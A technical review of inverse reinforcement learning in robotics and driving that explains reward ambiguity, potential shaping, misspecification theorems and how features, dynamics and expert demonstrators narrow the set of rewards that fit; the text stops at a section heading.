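# Engineered assumptions behind successful inverse reinforcement learning in robotics and driving

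## What inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from the observed behaviour of a person or system, called the demonstrator, given a model of the decisions the demonstrator faced. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action, and IRL assumes that the demonstrator acts to make the sum of those numbers large. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, an engineer writes down the reward function and a program searches for behaviour that scores well on it.

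Roboticists took up the inverse problem largely because writing down the reward is hard. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave driving as their example. A driver trades off following distance, speed, lane choice, distance from pedestrians and the nuisance of changing lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but did not believe they could state how much weight each factor should get. They reported that, in practice, engineers adjusted a reward by hand until the robot did what they wanted. Engineers have since used IRL to fly a helicopter through aerobatics, to choose routes for Google Maps and to drive cars and trucks.

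### A driving example

Abbeel and Ng's small highway simulator is simple enough to illustrate the basic terms. The car travels at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, on a three-lane road. A *state* describes the situation at one instant, here the positions of all the cars. An *action* is one of five things the car can do: steer to the left, middle or right lane, or leave the road on either side and drive parallel to it. The *dynamics* are the rule, often probabilistic, that determines which state follows from a state and an action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and a *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions that results from following one. Together, the states, actions, dynamics and reward make up a Markov decision process.

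A *feature* is a measured property that the reward may depend on. The simulator had 15 of them. Five indicated which lane or roadside strip the car was in, and ten recorded the distance to the closest car in its lane, to the nearest car length. Abbeel and Ng assumed a *linear reward*, a weighted sum of the features:

R(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w₁₅φ₁₅(s)

Here φ(s) lists the feature values in state s, and w lists the weights, which are all the program has to learn. A distance of zero means a collision. A large negative weight on collisions and a small positive weight on being in the right lane describe a cautious driver. A positive weight on collisions would describe a driver who tries to hit other cars.

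With a linear reward, a policy's average total reward depends only on 15 numbers, called its *feature expectations* and written μ(π) for a policy π. Each is the average total of one feature that the policy accumulates, usually with later moments counting for less. The average total reward is w · μ(π), so two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same average total reward whatever the weights w are.

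Abbeel and Ng chose the speed, the five actions, the 15 features and the linear form of the reward before any learning began. None of the features records a lane change, so no set of weights can express a dislike of changing lanes too often, even though Abbeel and Ng listed that dislike among the things drivers care about.

### The inverse problem

Control theory researchers studied this question before machine learning researchers did. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, asked which criteria would make a given control policy optimal, and solved some simple cases. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, considered a narrow class of systems with linear dynamics, a linear control law, a quadratic cost (a cost is a negative reward) and a single control variable. He sought the set of all costs under which a given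 control law is optimal, rather than a single cost.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the problem for Markov decision processes and characterised the set of all rewards that make an observed policy optimal. Oh, in the course slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives their condition in a few lines. Let the reward depend on the state only, and let V(s) be the total future reward that the demonstrator can expect from state s. The observed action a* is optimal in s exactly when, for every other action a,

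Σ P(s′ | s, a*) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that s′ follows from s and a, and the sums run over all the states s′ that might come next. In words, no other action leads on average to a better place.

If the reward is zero everywhere, V is also zero everywhere, so both sides of the inequality are zero and the condition holds for any action. A zero reward therefore fits a driver who is careful, reckless or steering at random. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Ng and Russell with noticing this first.

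Several rewards can fit the same behaviour equally well, a problem usually called *ambiguity* or partial identifiability. A reward of zero everywhere is the most extreme case. Doubling a reward does not change the best behaviour. If the reward may depend on actions, one that gives a point for whatever the driver did, and nothing for anything else, also fits perfectly. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note that the reward remains undetermined even with perfect information about optimal behaviour, so more data does not resolve the ambiguity.

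Ng and Russell used a heuristic to choose among the rewards that fit: they looked for the one that separates the observed policy most sharply from the alternatives. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all policies equally good. They could solve this efficiently as a linear program. But the preference for a sharp separation comes from the engineer. Nothing in the behaviour itself favours it, since a driver may be close to indifferent between two lanes.

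### Three rules for fitting a reward

Most of the projects in robotics and driving fit their rewards with one of three rules or a descendant of one. Abbeel and Ng's rule is to match feature expectations. They look for a policy π whose feature expectations lie within a small distance ε of the demonstrator's, μ_E:

‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The search starts from a random policy. The program finds the weights, with a cap on their overall size, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It computes the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to the list, and repeats until the remaining margin is at most ε. Each round thus picks one reward among many by preferring a wide gap, much as Ng and Russell did. The final output is the list of policies rather than a reward, and each computed policy is optimal for a different set of weights. An engineer selects one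 policy by inspection, or the program mixes them at random. Abbeel and Ng stated that their algorithm need not recover the true reward, so the ambiguity about the reward remains unresolved. If the true reward is linear in the chosen features, matching the feature expectations is enough to match the demonstrator's performance.

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, wanted a single set of weights that would serve on many maps. A person supplies an example path yᵢ on each training map i. Let f(y) be the feature totals along a path y, and let Lᵢ(y) be a loss that measures how far y departs from the example, for instance the number of places it visits that the teacher did not. In its simplest form the rule is:

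minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ζᵢ, subject to w · f(yᵢ) + ζᵢ ≥ w · f(y) + Lᵢ(y) for every path y on map i

The example path must outscore every alternative, by a larger margin the more the alternative differs from it. The slack ζᵢ ≥ 0 allows a shortfall, which is penalised with weight C. Setting all the weights to zero incurs a large penalty, because the slack must then cover the whole loss of the worst path. The term ½‖w‖² favours small weights and makes the best set unique. That set depends on the loss function and on the units the engineer used for the features, neither of which the demonstrator supplied. Ratliff and colleagues aimed to reproduce behaviour and did not claim to have found anyone's real reward. They described their method as agnostic about whether one exists.

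Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected to both approaches. Many policies share the same feature totals, so matching the totals does not settle which policy to use. The margin rule has trouble when the demonstrator is imperfect, since there may be no reward that makes the demonstrated path both optimal and clearly better than the rest. Their own rule drops the assumption of optimal behaviour and gives every trajectory τ a probability. Where the dynamics involve no chance,

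P(τ) = exp(w · f(τ)) / Z(w)

where Z(w) is the sum of the exponentials over all trajectories, so that the probabilities add up to one. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra point of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. The program picks the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. At those weights the model's expected feature totals equal the demonstrator's. Of all the distributions over trajectories with those totals, this one has the highest entropy, which means that it commits itself to no preference between paths beyond what the totals require. A reward of zero would make every trajectory equally likely, so it fits only a demonstrator who really does wander at random.

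The *behavioural model*, the assumed link from reward to behaviour, excludes zero here, and a different model would give a different reward. Ziebart and colleagues illustrated this with three equally good routes between two points. Their rule gives each route a probability of one third. A model that applies the same exponential to each action in turn, instead of to whole routes, gives one route a probability of one half and the other two a quarter each. If drivers split evenly among the three, an engineer would conclude that the routes are equally good under Ziebart's rule, but not under the action-by-action model.

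Some ambiguity still remains. In the highway simulator, exactly one of the five position features is on at any moment, so adding the same number to all five weights raises the reward of every trajectory of a given length by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged. This ambiguity is harmless for driving on the same highway, but others may not be.

### Three claims that a success may support

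A report that IRL worked may refer to any of three results. *Imitation performance* means that the learned behaviour resembles the demonstrator's or accomplishes the task as well as the demonstrator does. *Transfer* means that the inferred reward also produces the right behaviour under dynamics or in situations that nobody demonstrated. *Reward recovery* means that the inferred reward matches what the demonstrator wants, up to differences that do not matter for the intended use. Evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

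Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment shows how closely a learner can imitate a driver without necessarily recovering the driver's reward function. One of the two researchers drove the simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately dangerous. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds per style, and a person chose among the resulting policies. The learner recognisably reproduced every style. In the "nice" style, which avoids collisions and prefers the right lane to the middle and the middle to the left, demonstrator and learner both spent about 60 per cent of the time in the right lane and almost never hit anything.

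The fitted weights for that style were 0.0318 for the right lane, 0.0078 for the middle and 0.0077 for the left. They favor the right lane but barely distinguish the middle from the left, though the learned policy still used the middle lane more than twice as often as the left. Abbeel and Ng thought the weights generally made intuitive sense, but noted that their theory guarantees nothing about them. Nobody had written down a true reward for any style, so the weights could only be checked against the verbal descriptions.

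Transfer is a harder test because it can expose a wrong reward. Ratliff and colleagues trained their planner on a single example path across one region of a satellite image, then had it plan in a separate region. The planner followed roads there when the example had followed a road, and stayed among trees when the example had kept to the trees.

Arora and Doshi's general argument for expecting this sort of result is that a small change in the environment, such as noisier dynamics, can make a learned policy useless while the reward stays valid. That seems right for the demonstrator's actual reward, but less clearly right for a reward fitted to demonstrations. Suppose a driver keeps to the right on a road where every exit is on the right. "Prefers the right lane" and "prefers to be near the exit" fit this behavior equally well, but they imply different behavior at a left-hand exit. A test on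 a new road can distinguish them only if that road has a left-hand exit.

*Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) gives a simulated example in which the learned reward misses part of the true one. An agent crosses an 8-by-8 grid in which some cells are unsafe, and one move in five goes astray at random. Even an expert that is optimal for the true reward enters an unsafe cell within 64 steps 24.6 per cent of the time. Zhou and Li gave Abbeel and Ng's algorithm 10,000 demonstrations, all of which reached the goal without touching an unsafe cell. The learned reward was high at the goal but much the same in unsafe cells as in neighbouring ones, and the resulting policy entered an unsafe cell 82.6 per cent of the time. The learner had seen no failures from which to infer the expert's aversion to unsafe cells, and anyone who checked only whether the agent headed for the goal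 might have missed the error.

Recovery is awkward to measure even in simulation. Arora and Doshi point out that comparing the values of two rewards is misleading, because rescaling a reward changes its values but not the best behaviour. Counting the states in which two policies disagree is also misleading, because a single wrong action in a critical state can ruin the task. They prefer to compare how much reward the demonstrator's policy and the learned policy each earn under the true reward. This requires knowing the true reward, which an experimenter can specify for a simulated demonstrator but cannot observe in a helicopter pilot or a taxi driver. Field projects can therefore measure imitation directly, and sometimes transfer, but their evidence for recovery has to be indirect.

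Behaviour alone leaves the reward ambiguous. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, fits any pilot's flying and any driver's route, but it would not have helped anyone fly a helicopter or choose a road. The engineers still ended up with useful rewards, so something besides the demonstrations must have excluded the useless ones or kept the remaining differences from mattering.

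## Proofs of how ambiguous the reward is

Discarding the zero reward still leaves many rewards that fit a given behaviour. Researchers have worked out which rewards fit when the reward can be any function of the state, the action and the next state, and many of them look nothing like one another. Most of the differences do not matter for the task that the demonstrator performed, but some matter a great deal when the reward is used to plan under other conditions.

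### Potential shaping

Suppose two routes lead from O to D, one through A with a total cost of 10 and one through B with a total cost of 12. A driver who minimises total cost goes through A. Now assign each place a number h, with h = 0 at O, 3 at A, −2 at B and 1 at D, and add h(end) − h(start) to the cost of every road.

| Road | Old cost | Change | New cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| O to A | 4 | 3 − 0 = +3 | 7 |
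| A to D | 6 | 1 − 3 = −2 | 4 |
| **Whole route through A** | **10** | **+1** | **11** |
| O to B | 7 | −2 − 0 = −2 | 5 |
| B to D | 5 | 1 − (−2) = +3 | 8 |
| **Whole route through B** | **12** | **+1** | **13** |

The number at the middle place is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, leaving h(D) − h(O) = 1 for both routes. The route through A is therefore still better by 2. Watching imperfect drivers does not reveal which set of costs they have either. Under Ziebart and colleagues' rule, about 88 per cent of drivers go through A when it is better by 2, and it is better by 2 under both sets.

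The two sets of costs rank the individual roads differently, though. Of the four roads, O to A has the lowest old cost and O to B the highest, while A to D has the lowest new cost and B to D the highest, so a council deciding which road to improve might pick the wrong one. A driver at O who only wants a petrol station, and can find one at A or B, should go to A under the old costs (4 against 7) but to B under the new ones (5 against 7).

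This kind of change is *potential shaping*. In general it turns a reward R into

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ, the potential, assigns any number to each state, and γ is the discount factor, by which each further step into the future shrinks a reward. (The road example has γ = 1 and, since it uses costs, Φ = −h.) Added up over a long trajectory, everything cancels except −Φ at the starting state, which no later choice can affect. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the dynamics.

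The proof needs a condition that the road example breaks. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, require the potential to be zero at terminal states, where the task ends. Here h(D) is 1, which raises the lower total from 10 to 11, so a driver who values the trip at 10.5 and may stay at home does not go. If h(D) is 0 instead, the last roads cost 3 and 7, the totals return to 10 and 12, and the driver goes. But an engineer who has only records of completed trips cannot tell whether h(D) should be 0 or 1, because that would take data on people who decided not to go.

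### The full set of rewards that fit

Potential shaping gives some of the rewards that fit a behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, found all of them for one kind of noisy demonstrator, who maximises total reward plus a bonus for randomness. The bonus is λ times the entropy of the choice of action, so a larger λ means a noisier demonstrator. Let π(a | s) be the probability that this demonstrator takes action a in state s, and suppose the engineer knows these probabilities exactly, along with λ, γ and the dynamics. Choose any function v of the state. There is then exactly one reward under which π is the demonstrator's best policy and v(s) is the total the demonstrator can expect from s onwards:

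f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

The observed behaviour fixes π but leaves v free. If v is zero everywhere, the reward is just λ log π(a | s), and the demonstrator seems to care only about the current action. A driver who brakes for a pedestrian would then do so because braking is rewarding in itself. With another choice of v, the driver brakes because of what would happen otherwise. Both rewards predict braking in the same situations.

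With 100 states and 5 actions, the reward consists of 500 numbers. The action probabilities in each state must add up to one, so the policy supplies only 400 independent numbers. The ambiguity therefore has 100 degrees of freedom, one for each state. Changing v amounts to potential shaping, averaged over the possible next states, so shaping accounts for the entire ambiguity in this setting.

Skalse and colleagues extended the analysis to rewards that also depend on the next state. This adds a second freedom, which they call S′-redistribution, in which the reward may shift between the possible outcomes of an action as long as the average stays the same. Suppose a car skids on a certain bend once in 100 times. Adding 1 to the reward for holding the road and subtracting 99 from the reward for skidding leaves the average unchanged, because 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 99 = 0, so no driver would behave differently.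 Skalse and colleagues proved that potential shaping and redistribution together make up the exact ambiguity for two standard models of a noisily optimal demonstrator. One is maximum causal entropy, the model that Cao and colleagues used. The other is *Boltzmann rationality*, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with the total reward it would bring if all later actions were optimal.

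A perfectly optimal demonstrator reveals less. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ have the same optimal actions exactly when some function Ψ of the state satisfies

E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality for the actions that are optimal under R₁ and for no others. Here E is the average over the next state S′. In other words, one can choose any value for each state, set the rewards of the best actions to match, and give every other action any reward that falls short. A driver who always goes through A might think the route through B costs 10.01 or 1,000. Noisy drivers would at least show how large the difference is, through how often they choose B. And if the engineer sees only trajectories, an optimal demonstrator never enters some states at all. A reward can then be high even in a crashed helicopter, provided that the step into the crash carries a large enough penalty to keep it unattractive.

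This ambiguity doesn't matter if the engineer wants an optimal policy for the same environment, because every reward in the set leads to the same optimal policies. For the two noisy models, the rewards in the set also give the same ranking of all policies, but for the optimal model they generally do not. This could matter in practice, because planning programs often find a good policy instead of the best one, and the engineer then relies on the reward to tell good policies from bad.

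Data from other environments can shrink these sets. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let an experimenter choose the dynamics and observe an optimal agent under them. With well-chosen environments, only the reward's scale and an added constant remain unknown, and neither affects behaviour in any environment.

### When the demonstrator's rationality is also unknown

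The results so far assume that the engineer has the right behavioural model. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes a person by a pair (p, R), where R is the reward and p is a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy. If a driver always goes through B, she may like the road through B, or she may want the quickest route and wrongly think it goes through B.

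If nothing is assumed about the planner, which turns a reward into a policy, then every reward fits every policy, because for any reward some planner produces that policy. Watching the driver in other towns may not help, since she may misjudge the roads there too. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show how badly a machine acting on her behalf could do. Whatever policy the machine follows, under some reward it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

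Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple hypotheses, as statisticians often do when too many fit the data, does not resolve the ambiguity. They measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest program that generates it. They take the shortest program for any pair that fits the behaviour, run it to obtain the policy, and add a few lines that package the policy as a new, absurd pair. One such pair combines a planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero. Another combines a planner that looks only at the next action with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does. The extra lines are short in any reasonable programming language, so these absurd pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest pair that fits the behaviour.

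The same reasoning applies to a pair with the opposite reward. Putting a minus sign in front of the reward and another inside the planner leaves the behaviour the same and makes the program hardly any longer. In this pair, the person wants the reverse of everything she seems to want and is consistently bad at getting it.

Armstrong and Mindermann also need the reasonable pair to be clearly longer than the minimum to conclude that simplicity would favour an absurd pair. They conjecture that it is, arguing that a reasonable pair has to contain a lot of detail about human error, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what people will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people disagree about what counts as irrational, across cultures and even with their own earlier judgements, and that nobody has found a simple rule for separating preferences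 from mistakes.

These arguments are weaker than the proof. A person's behaviour is very complicated, so a reasonable pair could be very complicated too and still be the shortest way to generate it. The absurd pairs would then be slightly longer. Similarly, "laws" of physics that simply list every event in the history of the universe are only slightly longer than the shortest description of that history, yet most people still think simplicity is a good guide to physical laws.

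This objection is much weaker against the result about opposite rewards, because a difference of a few symbols is a poor basis for choosing between a reward and its negative. A physicist who only wants predictions can use either of two descriptions that predict the same events, but an engineer who plans to maximise a reward has to get the sign right.

A practical answer, which Armstrong and Mindermann largely accept, is to make an assumption about the planner. They call such assumptions normative because the assumptions express a view about what counts as rational, which observation alone cannot supply. It seems safe to assume that an expert pilot is trying to fly well and mostly succeeds, and this is enough to exclude the opposite reward. Subtler biases are harder to exclude in this way. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data and ran into considerable practical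 difficulties.

### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Any assumption about the planner will be somewhat wrong. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how wrong the assumption can be, given unlimited data, before the inferred reward is wrong too. They counted the inferred reward as correct under a weaker standard if it had the same optimal policies as the true reward, and under a stronger standard if it ranked all policies in the same order.

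| Model the engineer assumes | Errors that still give the right optimal policies | Errors that still give the right ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None (the ranking is ambiguous even without an error) |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, in every state | A wrong noise level |
| Maximum causal entropy | A class with no simple description | A wrong noise level |

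The result for the Boltzmann model is fairly encouraging. Its guarantee holds for almost any pattern of driver mistakes, as long as the best choice at each junction is also the most common one. If most drivers miss a quicker turning at some junction, the guarantee no longer holds.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics, even under the weaker standard. Potential shaping explains the problem with the discount factor. Suppose an engineer infers a reward using a discount factor of 0.99 and then plans with 0.98. The potentials no longer cancel, so each visit to a state s after the start brings an unintended bonus of (0.99 − 0.98) × Φ(s). If Φ(s) is 1,000, the bonus is 10 points per visit, and nothing in the demonstrator's behaviour limits how large Φ(s) can be.

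Redistribution causes a similar problem when the dynamics change. If the car actually skids on the bend 2 per cent of the time, the adjustment that used to average zero now averages 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 99 = −1. An adjustment a million times larger would still fit the original behaviour, but it would now lower the average reward for taking the bend by a million. Skalse and colleagues had already proved a general version: wherever the dynamics have changed, a reward that fits the old behaviour can give each action any average reward. Their result relies on letting the reward depend on the next state.

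The theorems in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) count against any general guarantee that a nearly correct discount factor or nearly correct dynamics will give a similar reward. In 2023, Skalse and Abate had expected that they would. The theorems measure the distance between two rewards from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the rewards rank all policies in the same order. For a noisily optimal demonstrator, all rewards that fit the behaviour are at distance 0 from one another in the original environment. After any change to the dynamics, even a small one in a single state, the largest distance between them is 1. The same happens after any change to the discount factor, as long as the choice of action affects what happens next.

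These results place no restrictions on the reward. Skalse and Abate noted in 2023 that the negative results may not hold when the reward must come from a narrower family.

### Acting on an ambiguous reward

An engineer who cannot narrow the set down can still choose an action that does tolerably well for every reward in it. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose to choose the x that minimises

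max L(r, x), taken over all rewards r in F

where F is the set of rewards that fit the data and L(r, x) is the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward. The choice x might be a policy, or an estimate of how much someone prefers one policy to another. The minimum itself is useful to know, because it is the worst loss the engineer could suffer. If it is too high, the data are not good enough for the purpose. Lazzati and Metelli point out that many imitation methods, including Abbeel and Ng's, already amount to a choice of this kind.

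One example of the method uses a simulated three-lane road with a ball, a square and a triangle on it. A simulated person, Alice, values these at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The program has to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left, and the true answer is 0.39. It receives one demonstration and five comparisons. The rewards that fit this evidence give answers from −0.62 to 1.02, so the evidence doesn't show which policy she prefers. The program picks the midpoint, 0.20, which is off by 0.19 and could have been off by at most 0.82. An arbitrary reward from the set could have been off by as much as 1.64.

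Another response is to pick one reward from the set by a fixed rule and study how accurately it can be estimated from data. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects a reward by least squares and bounds the error in estimating it from a finite amount of data. The demonstrator's own reward may be a different member of the set.

### What "worst case" covers

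The gap between 0.82 and 0.19 in Alice's example comes from which rewards the worst case includes. Lazzati and Metelli take the maximum over every reward that fits the evidence because they have no probabilities for those rewards. Skalse and Abate's distance of 1 is also a maximum over all the rewards that fit the behaviour, for a given change in dynamics or discount factor. Armstrong and Mindermann's bound covers every possible reward, since all of them fit when the planner is unknown. In each case, one bad reward is enough to make the theorem true, even if no person has ever held it and no program would select it.

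For instance, if h is 1,000 at A and zero everywhere else on the road map, the road from O to A costs 1,004 and the road from A to D costs −994, but the route still costs 10. These costs fit every trip from O to D perfectly. But no engineer would believe them, and a program that prefers small weights, like Ratliff and colleagues', would not return them.

The typical error in a project depends on which rewards demonstrators actually have and which of the rewards that fit their behaviour the program tends to choose. In 2023, Skalse and Abate sketched how a proof could account for both. Suppose there is a 95 per cent probability that the true reward belongs to some family, such as rewards that are zero almost everywhere, and the program always chooses from that family when it can. A tolerance result that holds within the family then applies with a probability of at least 95 per cent. The engineer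 has to supply the family and the probability.

The theorems can also understate the ambiguity in a real project. Their ambiguity sets contain the rewards that remain possible after unlimited data from a demonstrator who follows the assumed model exactly. An engineer with a few minutes of flying by a human pilot also faces sampling error and a wrong model of the pilot's behaviour.

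## Proofs of what features, known dynamics and expert demonstrators remove

The theorems on ambiguity allow the reward to be any function of the state, the action and the next state. Engineers narrow the problem before fitting a reward by choosing a short list of features, a model of the dynamics and a demonstrator they consider skilled. Some of these choices shrink the set of rewards that fit the demonstrations, while others leave the set unchanged but make the differences between those rewards harmless for the demonstrated task.

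### Features

Suppose a driver cares only about time and left turns, so that the cost of a route to her is

minutes + c × (number of left turns)

The engineer wants to know c, the number of minutes that avoiding one left turn is worth to the driver. One day she takes a 12-minute route with no left turns over a 10-minute route with two. If she minimises travel time plus c minutes per left turn, then 12 ≤ 10 + 2c, so c is at least 1. Another day she takes a 10-minute route with two left turns over a 15-minute route with none. Then 10 + 2c ≤ 15, so c is between 1 and 2.5 minutes. Without the features, every road would have its own unknown penalty, and the same two choices would barely constrain any of them.

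The features also rule out potential shaping, which adds h(end) − h(start) to the cost of each stretch of road. For the engineer's formula to express this, the added amount must equal α × minutes + β × left turns on every stretch, for some α and β. If a car drives round a block and returns to the same spot facing the same way, the added amounts sum to zero. A loop of right turns takes time but has no left turns, so α must be zero. A loop in the other direction has four left turns, so β must be zero too.

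In general, a shaping term survives only if it lies in the *span* of the features, meaning that some weighted sum of the features equals it for every state and action. In the earlier case of 100 states and 5 actions, with 15 features, this condition gives 500 equations in only 115 unknowns, and usually only the zero shaping term satisfies them.

In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) give a test for whether noisily optimal behaviour determines the reward exactly. It does if the rank of the features and shaping terms together equals the sum of their separate ranks, where rank is the largest number of linearly independent members in a set. An engineer who knows the dynamics can run the test before collecting any data.

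Some ordinary lists of features fail this condition. Abbeel and Ng's highway features fail it harmlessly, because they can express a constant reward. A feature for the distance gained towards the destination causes a more serious failure. Every completed trip from O to D gains the same total distance, so records of completed trips cannot determine the feature's weight. That weight would still matter to a planner that looks only a few seconds ahead.

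The number of features matters more than the linear form. Abbeel and Ng point out that a linear reward with a separate feature for every state-action pair can represent any reward.

All of this depends on having the right features. Suppose the 10-minute route on the first day also crossed a toll bridge, which the driver dislikes as much as k extra minutes. Her choice then shows only that 2c + k is at least 2. If k is 2 or more, she may not mind left turns at all, but an engineer who left out the toll would still conclude that she dislikes each one at least as much as an extra minute. Further trips might expose the mistake if her choices don't fit any value of c.

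A few correct features can make a reward identifiable. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) simulated a firm deciding how much to invest, with 400 states and 20 actions. An unrestricted reward has 8,000 unknowns, and observing the firm under two levels of market volatility did not determine them. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment made it exactly identifiable.

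An engineer who does not know the features may still assume there are few of them. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that may change at every time step, which makes the ambiguity even worse. One of their methods looks for a reward that needs as few features as possible, and finds the features itself by solving an approximation of the problem. The other looks for a reward that changes as rarely as possible. It works backwards from the end of the task, extending each period for as long as a single reward can explain the behaviour before starting a new one. Shehab and colleagues proved that this gives the fewest possible changes.

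This use of simplicity avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's objection because Shehab and colleagues fix the planner in advance and compare only rewards. But several rewards may still fit the demonstrations within a period, and the program picks one of them. If a demonstrator's priorities changed often, the inferred reward would change too rarely.

### Known dynamics

The engineer also has to know what the demonstrator's actions do. Let x be a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane. At each step a controller applies a correction u, and the distance becomes

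x′ = x + bu

where b measures how strongly the vehicle responds. The controller minimises the sum of qx² + ru² over all future steps. Only the ratio q/r affects its behaviour, and an observer wants to infer this ratio.

The best correction is proportional to the distance, u = −kx for some gain k, and the total future cost is px² for some p. After the correction, the distance is (1 − bk)x. Two conditions hold at the best k:

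rk = bp(1 − bk)

p = q + rk² + p(1 − bk)²

The first means that a slightly larger or smaller correction would not lower the total cost. The second splits the total into the cost of this step and the cost of all later ones. The first condition gives p(1 − bk) = rk/b, and putting this into the second gives p = q + rk/b. Multiplying by 1 − bk and using the first condition again leaves

q/r = k² / (1 − bk)

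If b = 1 and q/r = 1, then k² = 1 − k, so the gain is about 0.618. An observer who measures this gain and knows b = 1 recovers the correct ratio. An observer who wrongly assumes b = 0.5 gets 0.382/0.691, or about 0.55, with no sign of the error.

An observer who believes that b = 2 gets a negative number, so no cost with positive q and r fits. In this model, each correction overshoots the centre and leaves the vehicle 0.236x away on the other side. A correction of 0.382x would have left it equally close with less effort, so the larger one cannot be optimal. The observer can at least infer from this failure that the model is wrong.

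The error at b = 0.5 is harmless as long as the observer keeps using that value. Planning with b = 0.5 and a ratio of 0.55 reproduces the gain of 0.618, which is correct for the real vehicle. If someone later corrects the model to b = 1 but keeps the inferred ratio, the gain falls to about 0.517, although the true cost rises by only about 2 per cent.

A 2 per cent loss is tiny compared with the worst cases in Skalse and Abate's theorems about wrong dynamics. The loss is small because the cost here has no term in the product xu. A quadratic shaping term would contain that product, so the cost cannot include a large shaping term.

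Systems with more variables leave more room for ambiguity, even if the engineer knows the dynamics. *Statistically consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time indefinite linear-quadratic systems* (2022) does prove that behaviour over a fixed number of steps determines the state cost, given the control cost and some technical conditions. But *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators* (2023) finds cases in which the state cost remains ambiguous when the controller minimises its long-run average cost. It adds that a good estimate of the controller's gain is enough to predict its behaviour.

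*Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) shows that a separate cost on the final state reintroduces a form of shaping if it can vary independently of the other costs. The paper therefore also studies a narrower class, in which the final cost is a known multiple of the ordinary state cost.

Many vehicle controllers plan several steps ahead, apply the first action and then plan again. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (2026) analyzes such a controller when only the linear terms of its cost function are unknown. These terms shift the first action by the same amount in every state, and the shift has one number per control. Someone observing a vehicle with two controls can therefore learn at most two combinations of the linear terms, however long they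 watch.

### Expert demonstrators

Assuming that the driver is optimal gave a range for c. A noisy driver can reveal more, provided the engineer knows what kind of noise to expect. Suppose the driver follows Ziebart and colleagues' rule with weights −w₁ on minutes and −w₂ on left turns. She faces the two choices from the left-turn example many times. In the first she takes the route without left turns on 73 per cent of trips, and in the second she takes the route with two left turns on 88 per cent. Under the rule, the logarithm of the odds equals the difference in reward, so

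2w₂ − 2w₁ = 1 and 5w₁ − 2w₂ = 2

The solution is w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1.5, so a left turn is as bad for her as exactly 1.5 more minutes on the road. The extra precision comes entirely from the assumed noise. If she avoids left turns only when she has a passenger, no single value of c describes her, but the calculation still gives 1.5.

Rules that limit the demonstrator can hide part of the reward, even from an engineer who knows the rules. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a small example that fits a delivery company which lets its drivers use a toll road on at most three trips in four. A driver who values the toll road at 2 more than the alternative would choose it 88 per cent of the time if she could, but the rule limits her to 75 per cent. An engineer who does not know about the rule wrongly infers a difference of about 1.1, while one who does know learns only that the difference is at least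 1.1.

### A guarantee that does not need the true weights

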